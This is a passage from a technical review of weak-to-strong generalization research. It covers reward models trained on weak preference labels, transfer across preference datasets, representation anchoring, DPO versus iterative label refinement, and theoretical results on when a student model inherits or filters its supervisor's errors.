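Burns and colleagues got their best results by adding generative finetuning. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the preference data, without labels showing which responses people preferred. The idea came from earlier work in which a model trained to predict online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment. Predicting an assistant's responses might similarly make it easier for the student to represent their quality.

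The extra training raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. PGR also improved when the weak supervisors received it too.

The text included the responses that people had ranked worst, so it did not directly reveal their preferences. But some responses came from people or from stronger models. A student that learns to predict a better writer's text may learn things about good responses that its weak supervisor couldn't teach it. Burns and colleagues compared this to pretraining leakage and suggested collecting responses only from weaker models, but left that for later work. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the 10 to 20 points would remain for a superhuman model, which would have no better writer to learn from.

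Even with generative finetuning, the researchers reached a PGR of 30–40% only by using the human preferences to choose the best point to stop training.

### Moving to another preference dataset

OpenAI's comparisons are proprietary, so public follow-ups have to use other data. Anthropic's automated search for better methods, for instance, used chat preferences as one of its test tasks. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026) used six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness.

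| Dataset | Category | Basis of the preferences | Pairs for the student | Mean length of preferred response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpful | Human choices between two responses | 57,698 | 56 |
| HelpSteer3 | Helpful | Graded preferences from several annotators | 8,854 | 389 |
| UltraFeedback | Helpful | GPT-4 ratings on several dimensions | 26,874 | 275 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmless | Human choices between two responses | 21,127 | 38 |
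| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Comparisons of safer and less safe responses | 13,437 | 82 |
| RAIL | Harmless | Several responsible-AI criteria | 3,931 | 47 |

Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B. Each supervisor trained on half of one dataset and labelled the other half for the student. The researchers then tested both supervisor and student on held-out pairs from that source dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category, with no further training. This gives 12 tests on source datasets and 24 on other datasets.

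The study measures the student's gain over its supervisor in percentage points, separately for the source dataset, on which the student was trained, and for other datasets. A third measure, the net transfer score, is the gain on another dataset minus any amount by which the student falls below its supervisor on the source dataset.

The study tested naive finetuning, the auxiliary confidence loss, and SEAM, a 2025 method in which the strong model writes reasons based on stated principles and the weak model then chooses the label. It also proposed a new method, representation anchoring. The gains and counts in the table below are calculated from the study's accuracies. The ceiling in the last two columns is a strong model trained on correct labels from the test dataset.

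| Method | Mean gain, source | Mean gain, other datasets | Tests on other datasets where student trails supervisor | Gap to ceiling, source | Gap to ceiling, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 1.20 | 2.43 | 1 of 24 | 1.01 | 6.37 |
| Confidence loss | 0.65 | 2.53 | 5 of 24 | 1.56 | 6.27 |
| SEAM | −6.52 | 0.76 | 11 of 24 | 8.73 | 8.05 |
| Anchoring | 2.32 | 3.36 | 1 of 24 | −0.11 | 5.45 |

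The study concludes that gains on the source dataset can hide failure elsewhere, and some cases fit this description. The naive Llama student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gained 4.91 points on that dataset but only 2.65 and 2.26 on the other two. With Anthropic Harmless as the source, the gain was 3.09 points on that dataset and zero on RAIL.

But the naive student's gain was smaller than on the source dataset in only 7 of the 24 tests, and its average gain on other datasets was about twice as large. It scored below its supervisor once, by 0.04 points, and tied once. The strong models seem to handle unfamiliar data better than the weak ones, even when trained on weak labels.

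Absolute accuracy held up much less well. The Llama student trained on weak HelpSteer3 labels scored 75.74% on HelpSteer3 but 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing. It still beat its supervisor, which scored 52.96%. The same strong model scored 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful after training on correct HelpSteer3 labels, and 72.64% after training on correct Anthropic Helpful labels. So of the 18-point gap between the student and the 72.64% score, nearly 12 points come from training on a different dataset and about 6.5 from using weak labels.

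On average, training on the wrong dataset accounts for 5.22 points of the gap, and naive weak supervision adds only 1.15. If people could reliably judge only some kinds of response, perfect labels for those kinds would still leave most of the gap.

The cause of the transfer problem is uncertain because the datasets differ in many ways. HelpSteer3's prompts and preferred responses, for example, are several times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and the annotators had different instructions. The datasets also differ in what counts as correct. A model that does well on UltraFeedback agrees with GPT-4's ratings, which may not match what people prefer.

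These results are also evidence against using the confidence loss by default. On the source datasets, it did worse than naive finetuning on average. On other datasets, it did about as well as naive finetuning but fell below the supervisor more often. However, these students were small, and in the original experiment the loss worked best when students were far larger than their supervisors.

SEAM's results varied most. Its student scored below the supervisor on 10 of the 12 source datasets, by as much as 15.67 points. Yet the Qwen student trained with SEAM on HelpSteer3 reached 67.63% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 58.40% for the same model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels. Pretraining may have already captured the preferences of Anthropic's annotators better than HelpSteer3's labels do, and ordinary finetuning may have overridden what the model had learned.

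### Anchoring the student to its pretrained state

Representation anchoring tries to prevent this kind of loss. As the student processes a response, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, known as its hidden state. The method keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the student for moving its hidden states away from the copy's:

total loss = weak-label loss + λD

D is the squared difference between the two models' final-layer hidden states, averaged over the tokens of each response and summed over the two responses in the pair. The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty constrains the student. Training takes about 14% longer because the frozen copy must also process every response. The copy is not needed after training.

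Anchored students beat naively finetuned ones in 17 of the 24 tests on other datasets. The average improvement was about 0.9 points on those datasets and 1.1 points on the source datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy across random seeds was up to 0.77 points, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any one comparison.

Anchoring helped most clearly in the HelpSteer3 experiment with Llama, where it raised the student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.42% to 61.15%, slightly higher than training on correct HelpSteer3 labels did. The researchers also tried simpler restrictions on finetuning in this setting. The table gives the gain over the weak supervisor in percentage points.

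| Method | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Smaller LoRA update | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

All the restrictions improved transfer, so naive finetuning had probably changed this student too much. On UltraFeedback, the penalty on weight changes beat anchoring. Anchoring the middle layers instead of the final one also helped by 8.22 points on that dataset, but gave smaller gains on the other two.

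The researchers tried three values of λ and got the best results with the smallest, 0.0001. An even weaker penalty might work better, since they tested nothing between that value and zero, which is equivalent to naive finetuning. The most accurate student moved further from its pretrained state than students trained with stronger penalties, though generally less than students trained without a penalty.

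The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of the finished reward models, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. On HelpSteer3, it reached 75.19% with the anchored model and 71.07% with the naive one. On Anthropic Helpful, it reached 59.95% and 55.06%, respectively. This supports the idea that anchoring preserves information about preferences, at least in the one setting tested.

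Anchoring failed for Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The anchored student scored 2.61 points below its supervisor, while the naive student nearly matched the supervisor. No other value of λ or choice of layer fixed this. Even the strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored about a point below the weak model, so better handling of weak labels would probably not have been enough.

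### Choosing the best of several responses

A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs is weak evidence of how it behaves when a system uses it to select high-scoring responses. The top-scoring response among many candidates may be unusually good, or the reward model may have overrated it.

In a small test, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* used Llama reward models to choose the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. After training on HelpSteer3, the naive student picked the best response 45.17% of the time and the anchored student 48.86%. After training on UltraFeedback data, the figures were 53.55% and 55.47%. Random choice would be right about 25% of the time, so even the weaker models are useful for selection, but all the models miss the best response about half the time.

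A 2026 experiment in biology used selection among eight candidates. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of comparing whole responses. The questions concerned how switching off one gene affects another in a particular type of cell. Expert labels for millions of reasoning steps would have been too expensive, so the researchers combined labels from two kinds of automatic source:

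- A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged each step under three different prompts.
- Smaller Qwen3 models continued the reasoning from each step several times, and the step counted as good if at least half of the continuations reached the right answer.

Chan and colleagues chose each step's final label by majority vote and rated its reliability by how much the sources agreed on that step and on the 20 most similar steps. The process reward model, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, then scored eight solutions from a separate model, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one.

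For a cell type that was absent from the reward model's training data, this gave an average F1 score of 64.0. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Taking a single solution gave 53.2, and a majority vote over several gave 55.6. Training on 100,000 solutions selected for a balanced mix of reliability levels, instead of all 351,000, gave about 64.5. However, the selected data did not always give a higher score than the full set. When another model wrote the solutions, reward models trained on 100,000 examples scored 68.4 and 69.7, compared with 70.6 for the full set.

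This is good evidence that noisy labels can train a useful reward model. It doesn't test weak supervisors in the sense of the OpenAI experiment, because the main judge was eight times the size of the student and all the label sources used the correct final answer. Chan and colleagues argue that process reward models are needed because a solution can reach the right answer through bad steps, but their results measure only final answers, leaving open whether the chosen solutions also had better reasoning.

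Both studies optimise mildly, by selecting the best of eight responses, which can make a given response at most eight times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so it can train a model to regularly produce a response that the original model would almost never have produced.

### Training a model on weak comparisons

Burns and colleagues did not train an assistant against their reward models and listed robustness to such training as an open question. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* also left this question for later work. It cites 2025 methods, including weak-to-strong preference optimization, as showing that weak models can improve stronger ones through preference training. It also cites other studies in which students overfit to weak signals or inherited supervisor errors.

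The closest test here comes from Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model's own probabilities supply the score for a response y:

score(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π₀(y) is the probability that it gave before DPO began. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the model learns to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

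The setting β controls how much the model can change in response to a comparison, with a smaller β allowing larger changes. If response A scores 0.8 higher than response B, the ratio of A's probability to B's must grow about 2.2-fold when β is 1, but almost 3,000-fold when β is 0.1.

The tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), writing database queries, and following instructions safely. The models were Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, and a smaller model always supervised a larger one. One copy of the small model wrote demonstrations, which the large model first learned to imitate. A second copy chose one response from each pair the large model produced, which gave the preference labels for DPO. The researchers checked mathematical answers against the answer key and ran the database queries, so they measured true quality directly on those two tasks. GPT-4o judged the instruction-following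 responses.

Students trained to imitate their supervisors' demonstrations beat those supervisors on every task, but did much worse than students trained on correct demonstrations. Further training with DPO on the weak comparisons helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the student worse. On GSM8K, DPO improved the same student when the comparisons came from the answer key, so poor comparisons explain much of the failure.

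Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimisation, in which a model keeps improving its score after true quality has begun to fall. Smaller values of β consistently worked better with correct comparisons, but with weak ones they made the student worse, and only a narrow range of large values gave any improvement. A large β also kept the student close to its starting point, where it still had the errors it had learned from the weak demonstrations. Correcting those errors required large changes, which the weak comparisons were not reliable enough to guide.

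This suggests that a weakly supervised reward model could pass an accuracy test and still be a poor training target. The risk would be greater if the model were confidently wrong where its supervisor had been unsure, since training would then strongly reward outputs that exploit the error. But DPO differs from reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, which learns a score that can generalise beyond the supervisor's choices, as a strong student does in the original experiment. Ye and colleagues did not test that setup and say their findings may not carry over to it.

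Two experiments described earlier also trained models without reliable preferences. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics study, preference training based on the most common answer lowered accuracy on MATH with all three supervisors. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, and their assistant matched one trained with human labels on average. However, their preference data came from a search for coherent labels rather than from a weak supervisor, and another reward model was used to evaluate the assistant. None of these experiments combines a reward model trained by a weak supervisor, reinforcement learning against it, and an independent measure of true quality.

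### Using comparisons to correct the training data

Ye and colleagues proposed a different use for weak comparisons. Their method, iterative label refinement, corrects the demonstrations and then trains a new student on them. Each round has four steps:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train one copy of the large model on each half.
2. Have each copy write new answers for the half it did not train on, since it would tend to repeat the mistakes in its own half.
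3. Ask the weak supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration. Replace the demonstrations where it prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the choices it is most confident about.
4. Train the original pretrained model on the revised dataset.

Each round starts again from the pretrained model, so the new student does not directly inherit the previous student's errors. It can end up far from the first student without the strong push on individual comparisons that causes problems in DPO.

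Ye and colleagues argue that the data improves as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. The new answers must also be right at least about as often as the ones they might replace. Otherwise, even a fairly good supervisor could remove more correct answers than it adds. This condition is plausible because, in weak-to-strong generalization, students tend to be more accurate than the demonstrations they were trained on.

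Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and models, and on GSM8K its advantage was larger with the 70-billion-parameter student than with the 7-billion one. The supervisor's comparisons were necessary, since performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations with new answers without them. EleutherAI and Zhou et al. had also found no benefit from letting a student relabel its own data unchecked.

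Part of refinement's advantage over DPO may come from easier comparisons. The weak supervisor learned to compare by telling correct demonstrations from a small model's poorer attempts. Its task in refinement is fairly similar at first, comparing a small model's answer with a large model's, whereas in DPO it chooses between two answers from the large model. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because refinement also made better use of each comparison than DPO when the comparisons were reliable and only the demonstrations were poor.

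The researchers repeated the test with human supervisors. Online workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations for general instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and had 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps. Another later replaced that answer with the model's correct one. Over two rounds, with Llama 3 70B as the student and GPT-4o as the judge, refinement improved the student steadily. DPO improved it quickly with a small β before the gains levelled off, and only slowly with a large β.

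This is rare evidence from human supervision, but the comparisons were probably too easy to show how people judge work beyond their ability. The results most resembled the simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, and Ye and colleagues concluded that the workers could still compare these responses fairly well under time pressure. In the second round, the workers chose the model's answers less often. This may be because the new answers weren't consistently better or because they had become harder to evaluate in the time allowed, but the experiment doesn't show which.

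## Changing the supervisor's errors

Two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students, because a student copies some kinds of mistake more easily than others. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and gets a random 30% of them wrong. When the correct answer is yes, 70% of the labels are "yes". The student can't predict which labels are wrong, so its best prediction for each of these questions is a 70% chance that the label is "yes", and it correctly answers yes. With enough data, it could approach full accuracy even though only 70% of its labels are right.

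Suppose the supervisor mislabels the longest 30% of the questions and labels the rest correctly. The student can detect length, so it fits the labels best by giving the wrong answer to long questions. A student that fits these labels well will be right only 70% of the time, however much data it has.

### Measuring how much students copy

The agreement rate that Burns and colleagues used to measure copying includes both correct answers and mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, and its student keeps 95% of the correct answers and copies 60% of the mistakes, then

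agreement = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845

student accuracy = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785

This student copies most of the mistakes and still beats its supervisor by 8.5 points.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. This surprised them, because a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels and the researchers had not stopped training early in this comparison. The trend persisted when they measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy. They suggested that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited.

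A simpler possible explanation is that larger students know more. On a two-way question, a student copies the supervisor's mistake whenever it gets the same question wrong, so a student that knows more will copy fewer mistakes even if it could easily imitate the supervisor. The agreement figures can't separate the two explanations, so the better evidence comes from experiments in which Burns and colleagues controlled the supervisor's errors.

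In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a GPT-4-family model's internal activations on SciQ. Each supervisor could use only the first n features, with n ranging from 10 to 1,000. The student could use all the features, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000, with accuracies from about 58% to 85%. The students trained on those labels were hardly more accurate than their supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right.

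The researchers then kept the same label accuracies but made the errors random, and students became substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of the supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Burns and colleagues also finetuned whole models on artificial labels. They started from the correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a real weak model's accuracy, choosing which ones to flip by a different rule each time:

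- at random
- on the longest or the shortest prompts
- where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- where the strong ceiling model was most confidently correct

Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these sets of labels, although all had the same accuracy. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. With random errors, true accuracy often rose throughout training. Training on a real weak model's labels produced a mixture of these two patterns, often an early improvement followed by overfitting.

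### The misfit inequality

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives conditions under which a student must beat its supervisor, and a minimum for the improvement. The task is to predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Let f be the true value, w the supervisor's prediction and s the trained student's prediction. With E for the average over all inputs, the result is

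E(s − f)² ≤ E(w − f)² − E(s − w)²

The left side is the student's error, and the first term on the right is the supervisor's. The last term is the misfit, the error that remains after the student is fitted to the weak labels. The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

The proof needs four assumptions:

- Error means average squared difference.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the weak labels over all inputs, not just over a finite sample.
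- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, so a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This is true if training changes only the model's last linear layer.
- The set contains the true function.

It needs no assumption about how the supervisor makes its mistakes.

The geometric argument treats each model's predictions as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. Training takes the student to the point in its set nearest the supervisor, called the projection. The truth is also in the set. At the student's point, the angle between the direction of the supervisor and the direction of the truth must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step toward the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor, and convexity guarantees that this step stays in the set. That is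 impossible because the student is already at the nearest point. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem, and becomes an equality if the student's set is a linear space.

Suppose a question whose correct answer is 3 is worded in two ways. The student treats both wordings as the same question, so it must give both the same answer. The supervisor answers 5 to one wording and 2 to the other, so its mean squared error is (2² + 1²)/2 = 2.5. The student fits these labels best by answering 3.5 to both. Its misfit to the labels is then (1.5² + 1.5²)/2 = 2.25, and its true error is 0.5² = 0.25, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

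Another supervisor might answer about 4.58 to both wordings. Its error is also 2.5, but the student can match its answers perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the student inherits the whole error. The first supervisor's mistakes were mostly inconsistencies that the student couldn't represent, while the second was consistently wrong.

The paper also relaxes two of the assumptions. If the student's set only comes within a squared distance ε of the truth, and training uses n examples, the inequality still holds with high probability, but with extra terms. One term is proportional to √ε and the others to n^(−1/4), so halving the others takes 16 times as many examples.

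In experiments with small networks and 100 generated tasks, the student's gain was almost exactly equal to its misfit. The misfit also tracked the gain closely in tests on three datasets of molecular properties. In those tests, the strong model was a 12-layer transformer pretrained for 100 passes over its data, and the supervisors were two-layer transformers pretrained for two passes.

The theory suggests choosing among students that had different supervisors by picking the one with the smallest value of supervisor error minus misfit. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best of eight students. That student's true error was 1.07, compared with 1.24 for the worst. Its supervisor error minus misfit was 0.90, so the simple inequality didn't hold exactly and the extra terms mattered. Choosing the student with the widest supervisor would have given the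 same result. The rule also requires correct labels to measure the supervisor's true error.

Calculating the misfit requires no correct labels, but the misfit alone is not enough to tell whether the student improved. The same amount of disagreement can mean a gain or a loss, depending on which model represents the task better. When the researchers reversed the experiment and had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student had lost.

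The larger network doesn't always have the better representation. When the researchers cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the larger network learned a worse representation than the smaller one, and its misfit again corresponded to a loss.

These results cover only squared error, while most of the original experiment was classification. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to a family of error measures that includes cross-entropy. Their general result still requires the functions the student can learn to form a convex set, which is usually not the case for a finetuned neural network. For classification without a convex set, they get a similar inequality for students that are weighted averages of k strong models, with an extra error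 term that vanishes as k grows. This guarantee is weakest for a single model, which is what ordinary finetuning produces.

### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

The projection also explains why accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing a supervisor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split each supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part it can't, which it filters out. They drop the assumption that the student can represent the truth. If A is the error the student would have after training on correct labels, then for a student that learns by linear projection

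student error = A + inherited error

gain over supervisor = filtered error − A

In the simplest example, A is 2 and the error has only two directions, one that the student can represent and one that it can't. Two supervisors each have an average squared error of 5, with 4 in one direction and 1 in the other. The student's average error depends on whether the 4 or the 1 is in the direction it can represent.

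| Case | Supervisor error | Filtered | Inherited | A | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large error outside the student's reach | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Large error within the student's reach | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The student clearly beats its supervisors in the first case and does worse than them in the second. Knowing how strongly the supervisors' errors correlate with one another isn't enough to distinguish these cases either, because the share of errors that the student inherits rather than filters out can vary widely for the same correlations.

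Unlabeled data can't always show whether training on a supervisor's labels will help. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the same two supervisors make identical predictions on every input and only the correct answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25 in one situation but raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the other. Without correct labels, even unlimited inputs and predictions can't distinguish the two, so any procedure that relies on them to decide whether to train the student must be wrong at least half the time in one of the situations. The best weights also differ, with 5/8 on the first supervisor and 3/8 on the second in one situation and the reverse in the other.

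A few correct labels can provide the missing information. To weight m supervisors, a developer must estimate at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student's representation is. The extra error from imperfect weights is roughly the number of unknowns times the noise variance, divided by the number of correct labels. With eight unknowns, a variance of 1 and 400 labels, the extra error is about 0.02.

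It is still an open question how often a supervisor's accuracy is misleading in practice. Li and Cai's theory covers only squared error and students whose training is linear in the labels, and all their experiments use synthetic data. In one artificial group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction. With structured errors, accuracy was still informative, but the correlation fell to 0.34.

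### Similar models and misleading patterns

If a student inherits the errors it can represent, a supervisor that makes different errors from the student should be more useful than an equally accurate one that makes similar errors. Li and Cai cite 2025 work by Goel and colleagues as evidence that gains depend on how well the supervisor and student complement each other, not only on the supervisor's accuracy. But difference alone does not make a supervisor useful, since one that guesses at random also differs from the student.

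A supervisor's correct labels affect the student as well as its errors do. According to Shin and colleagues' account of overlapping patterns, the student needs correctly labelled examples that contain the hard pattern it should learn. A supervisor with harmless errors could still produce a poor student if it labels none of these examples correctly.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied spurious correlations, a common source of systematic error. These arise when a feature usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, photographs often show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak model trained on them may rely partly on the background and mislabel a cow standing on sand.

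In their mathematical model, both supervisor and student could learn the correct rule with enough good data, but the student represents the background more simply and separates it better from the animal. The supervisor trains on labelled data that includes a fraction of unusual examples, such as cows on sand. The student trains on different data labelled by the supervisor, with its own fraction of unusual examples.

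If the two fractions are equal, the student always beats the supervisor once it has enough weak labels. Its advantage is larger when the two models represent the background differently, which fits the idea that dissimilar supervisors are more useful. If the fractions differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited weak labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the squared difference between the fractions grows.

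In this model, a developer who balances the student's dataset, hoping to reduce bias, can therefore reduce the student's gain over its supervisor. Suppose unusual examples made up 5% of the supervisor's training data but make up 50% of the student's. The supervisor then has to label many examples of a kind it rarely saw in training.

Liu and colleagues found support for the theory on synthetic regression problems and real classification tasks. They also proposed a remedy for mismatched data. They first train the student on weak labels as usual, then retrain it on the examples where it is most confident, using generalized cross-entropy, a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The method does not require knowing which examples are unusual. They report consistent and substantial improvements on image benchmarks with ten pairs of models. Burns and colleagues found no benefit from the same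 loss by itself, so the selection of confident examples may matter more than the loss.

The failures on corrupted images in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* also involved supervisors labelling data unlike their training data. Students mostly kept their advantage in the reward-model tests, where the supervisor labelled familiar data and only the test data differed. Gains seem more at risk when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data than when only the test data changes, although the two sets of experiments also used different models and tasks.

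### Predicting which labels to trust

One response is to predict which labels are wrong and remove them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, did this by reading the supervisor's internal activations. Their method has four steps:

1. The supervisor answers questions from a dataset that has an answer key, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. A small network, the trust function, learns to predict these marks from the supervisor's hidden state at the last token of its answer.
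3. The supervisor answers questions from the target dataset, and the trust function scores each answer.
4. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores.

For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. For mathematics, they trained it on MATH, used it to select problems from the harder Omni-MATH collection, and tested the student models on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. For chess, both sets of puzzles came from Lichess.

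They report "recovery", which is the student's improvement over its untrained score as a share of the improvement it would get from training on correct labels. PGR instead measures improvement over the supervisor's score. The scores in the table below are percentages, and the PGRs are calculated from them. The unfiltered and correctly labelled training sets were the same size as the trusted one.

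| Task and models | Supervisor | Untrained student | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 96% | 0.99 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 101% | 1.00 |
| Maths, Qwen3 1.7B to 4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 93% | 0.95 |
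| Maths, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 91% | 0.97 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 76% | 0.50 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 110% | 1.13 |

Filtering helped in every row, but by very different amounts. It helped most in the first row, where unfiltered labels added only 0.9 points to the untrained student's score and trusted labels added 7.1. Recovery is a more demanding measure than PGR in that row, because the unfiltered student would have a PGR of 0.83, nearly all of it from what the student could do before training.

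In chess, recovery gives the higher figure. All the untrained models scored zero, probably in part because they didn't give their moves in the required form, so recovery also counts learning how to answer. The OLMo2 student had a recovery of 76% but closed only half the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling.

The paper's claim of "near-lossless" generalization therefore holds for some combinations of models but not all. The paper uses the term when a statistical test finds no significant difference between trusted and correct labels. On the knowledge tasks, the test found no significant difference in five of the eight combinations. Trusted labels did significantly better in one and significantly worse in two. Finding no significant difference also doesn't prove that the two kinds of labels work equally well.

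The students that beat their ceilings mostly benefited from a better choice of examples. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the trust function had selected for the Qwen3 14B student but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official best ones. The student then scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% when trained on the supervisor's moves. The original ceiling, from training on correct labels without this selection, was 39.9%. So 3.7 points of the 4.2-point advantage came from the choice of puzzles. With 43.6% as the ceiling, PGR would be about 1.01 instead of 1.13.

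The puzzles selected using the trust scores tended to be easier, but that alone doesn't explain the gain for large students. When the researchers chose puzzles of matching difficulty without using the scores, the 14B student scored 35.9%, slightly below the 38.1% for unfiltered labels.

The small remaining advantage over the official moves is plausibly due to flaws in the answer key. About 5% of the trusted moves were wrong according to the dataset, but the chess program Stockfish often rated them higher than the official answers, so some apparent supervisor errors were useful labels.

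Uzunoğlu and colleagues also built a chain in which each trained student supervised the next larger one, as in the original bootstrapping experiment, but used trust functions to filter the labels. The final 14B student reached 48.2%, compared with 39.1% for a chain without filtering. The gain is large, but the trust functions were trained on correctly labelled puzzles from the same source, which gave the chain reliable information that the original bootstrapping experiment did not use.

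Trust functions still worked when moved to datasets with the same answer format, but they did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The classifier in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had a similar problem when moved from science questions to mathematics. People could plausibly supply correct labels for easier problems in the same format, but the method would then depend on wrong answers to harder problems showing the same signs.

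Human supervision poses a more basic difficulty, because the method needs the supervisor's hidden states and a person has no activations that a developer could read in this way. Hidden states were very informative in chess, where the smallest Qwen3 model solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, yet about 95% of the moves its trust function kept were correct. A filter for human labels would have to use other evidence, such as the time spent on a question or the rater's stated confidence. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

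### Having the strong model rewrite the labels

Label refinement corrects weak labels instead of discarding them. The strong model is given some of the supervisor's questions and answers in its prompt, then writes its own answer to each training question, and these answers become the training labels. Yang and colleagues used a version of this in mathematics. In Ye and colleagues' iterative method, by contrast, the supervisor accepts a new answer only after comparing it with the old one.

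Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, asked whether refinement could ever lead to fully correct labels. They assume that a model has several hidden "concepts", or ways of answering, and that the desired model uses the same concepts as the pretrained one in different proportions. Examples from the supervisor help the strong model infer which concept is wanted. The probability that it gives a particular refined answer is

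Σ over concepts k of P(answer | question, k) × P̂(k | question)

P̂ is the weight the model puts on each concept after seeing the weak examples. Suppose the task always calls for the first concept, but after the examples the model puts 90% of its weight on that concept and 10% on a second. One refined answer in ten then follows the wrong concept. Refining more questions in the same way doesn't change that share. Better examples might reduce it, but in this model it generally reaches zero only if the examples rule out the second concept.

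Direct training on weak labels also leaves an error that more data can't remove, because the student learns the supervisor's bias. Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealised procedure that converges to the correct answers by separating the hidden concepts mathematically. They consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, but it shows that the weak labels and the strong model together contain information that refinement doesn't use.

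This is consistent with the misfit inequality. Somerstep and colleagues require the student's error to fall to zero as the data grows, while the inequality guarantees only that the student beats its supervisor by a certain amount. In the example with the two wordings, the student removes 90% of its supervisor's error and still wouldn't meet the stricter requirement. Refinement can therefore be worth using even if it can't reach the ceiling. Somerstep and colleagues also ran an experiment on grade-school mathematics with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. The student learned no useful reasoning from direct training on weak solutions, and refinement did worse than training on solutions from a more capable model.

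### Which kind of error people make

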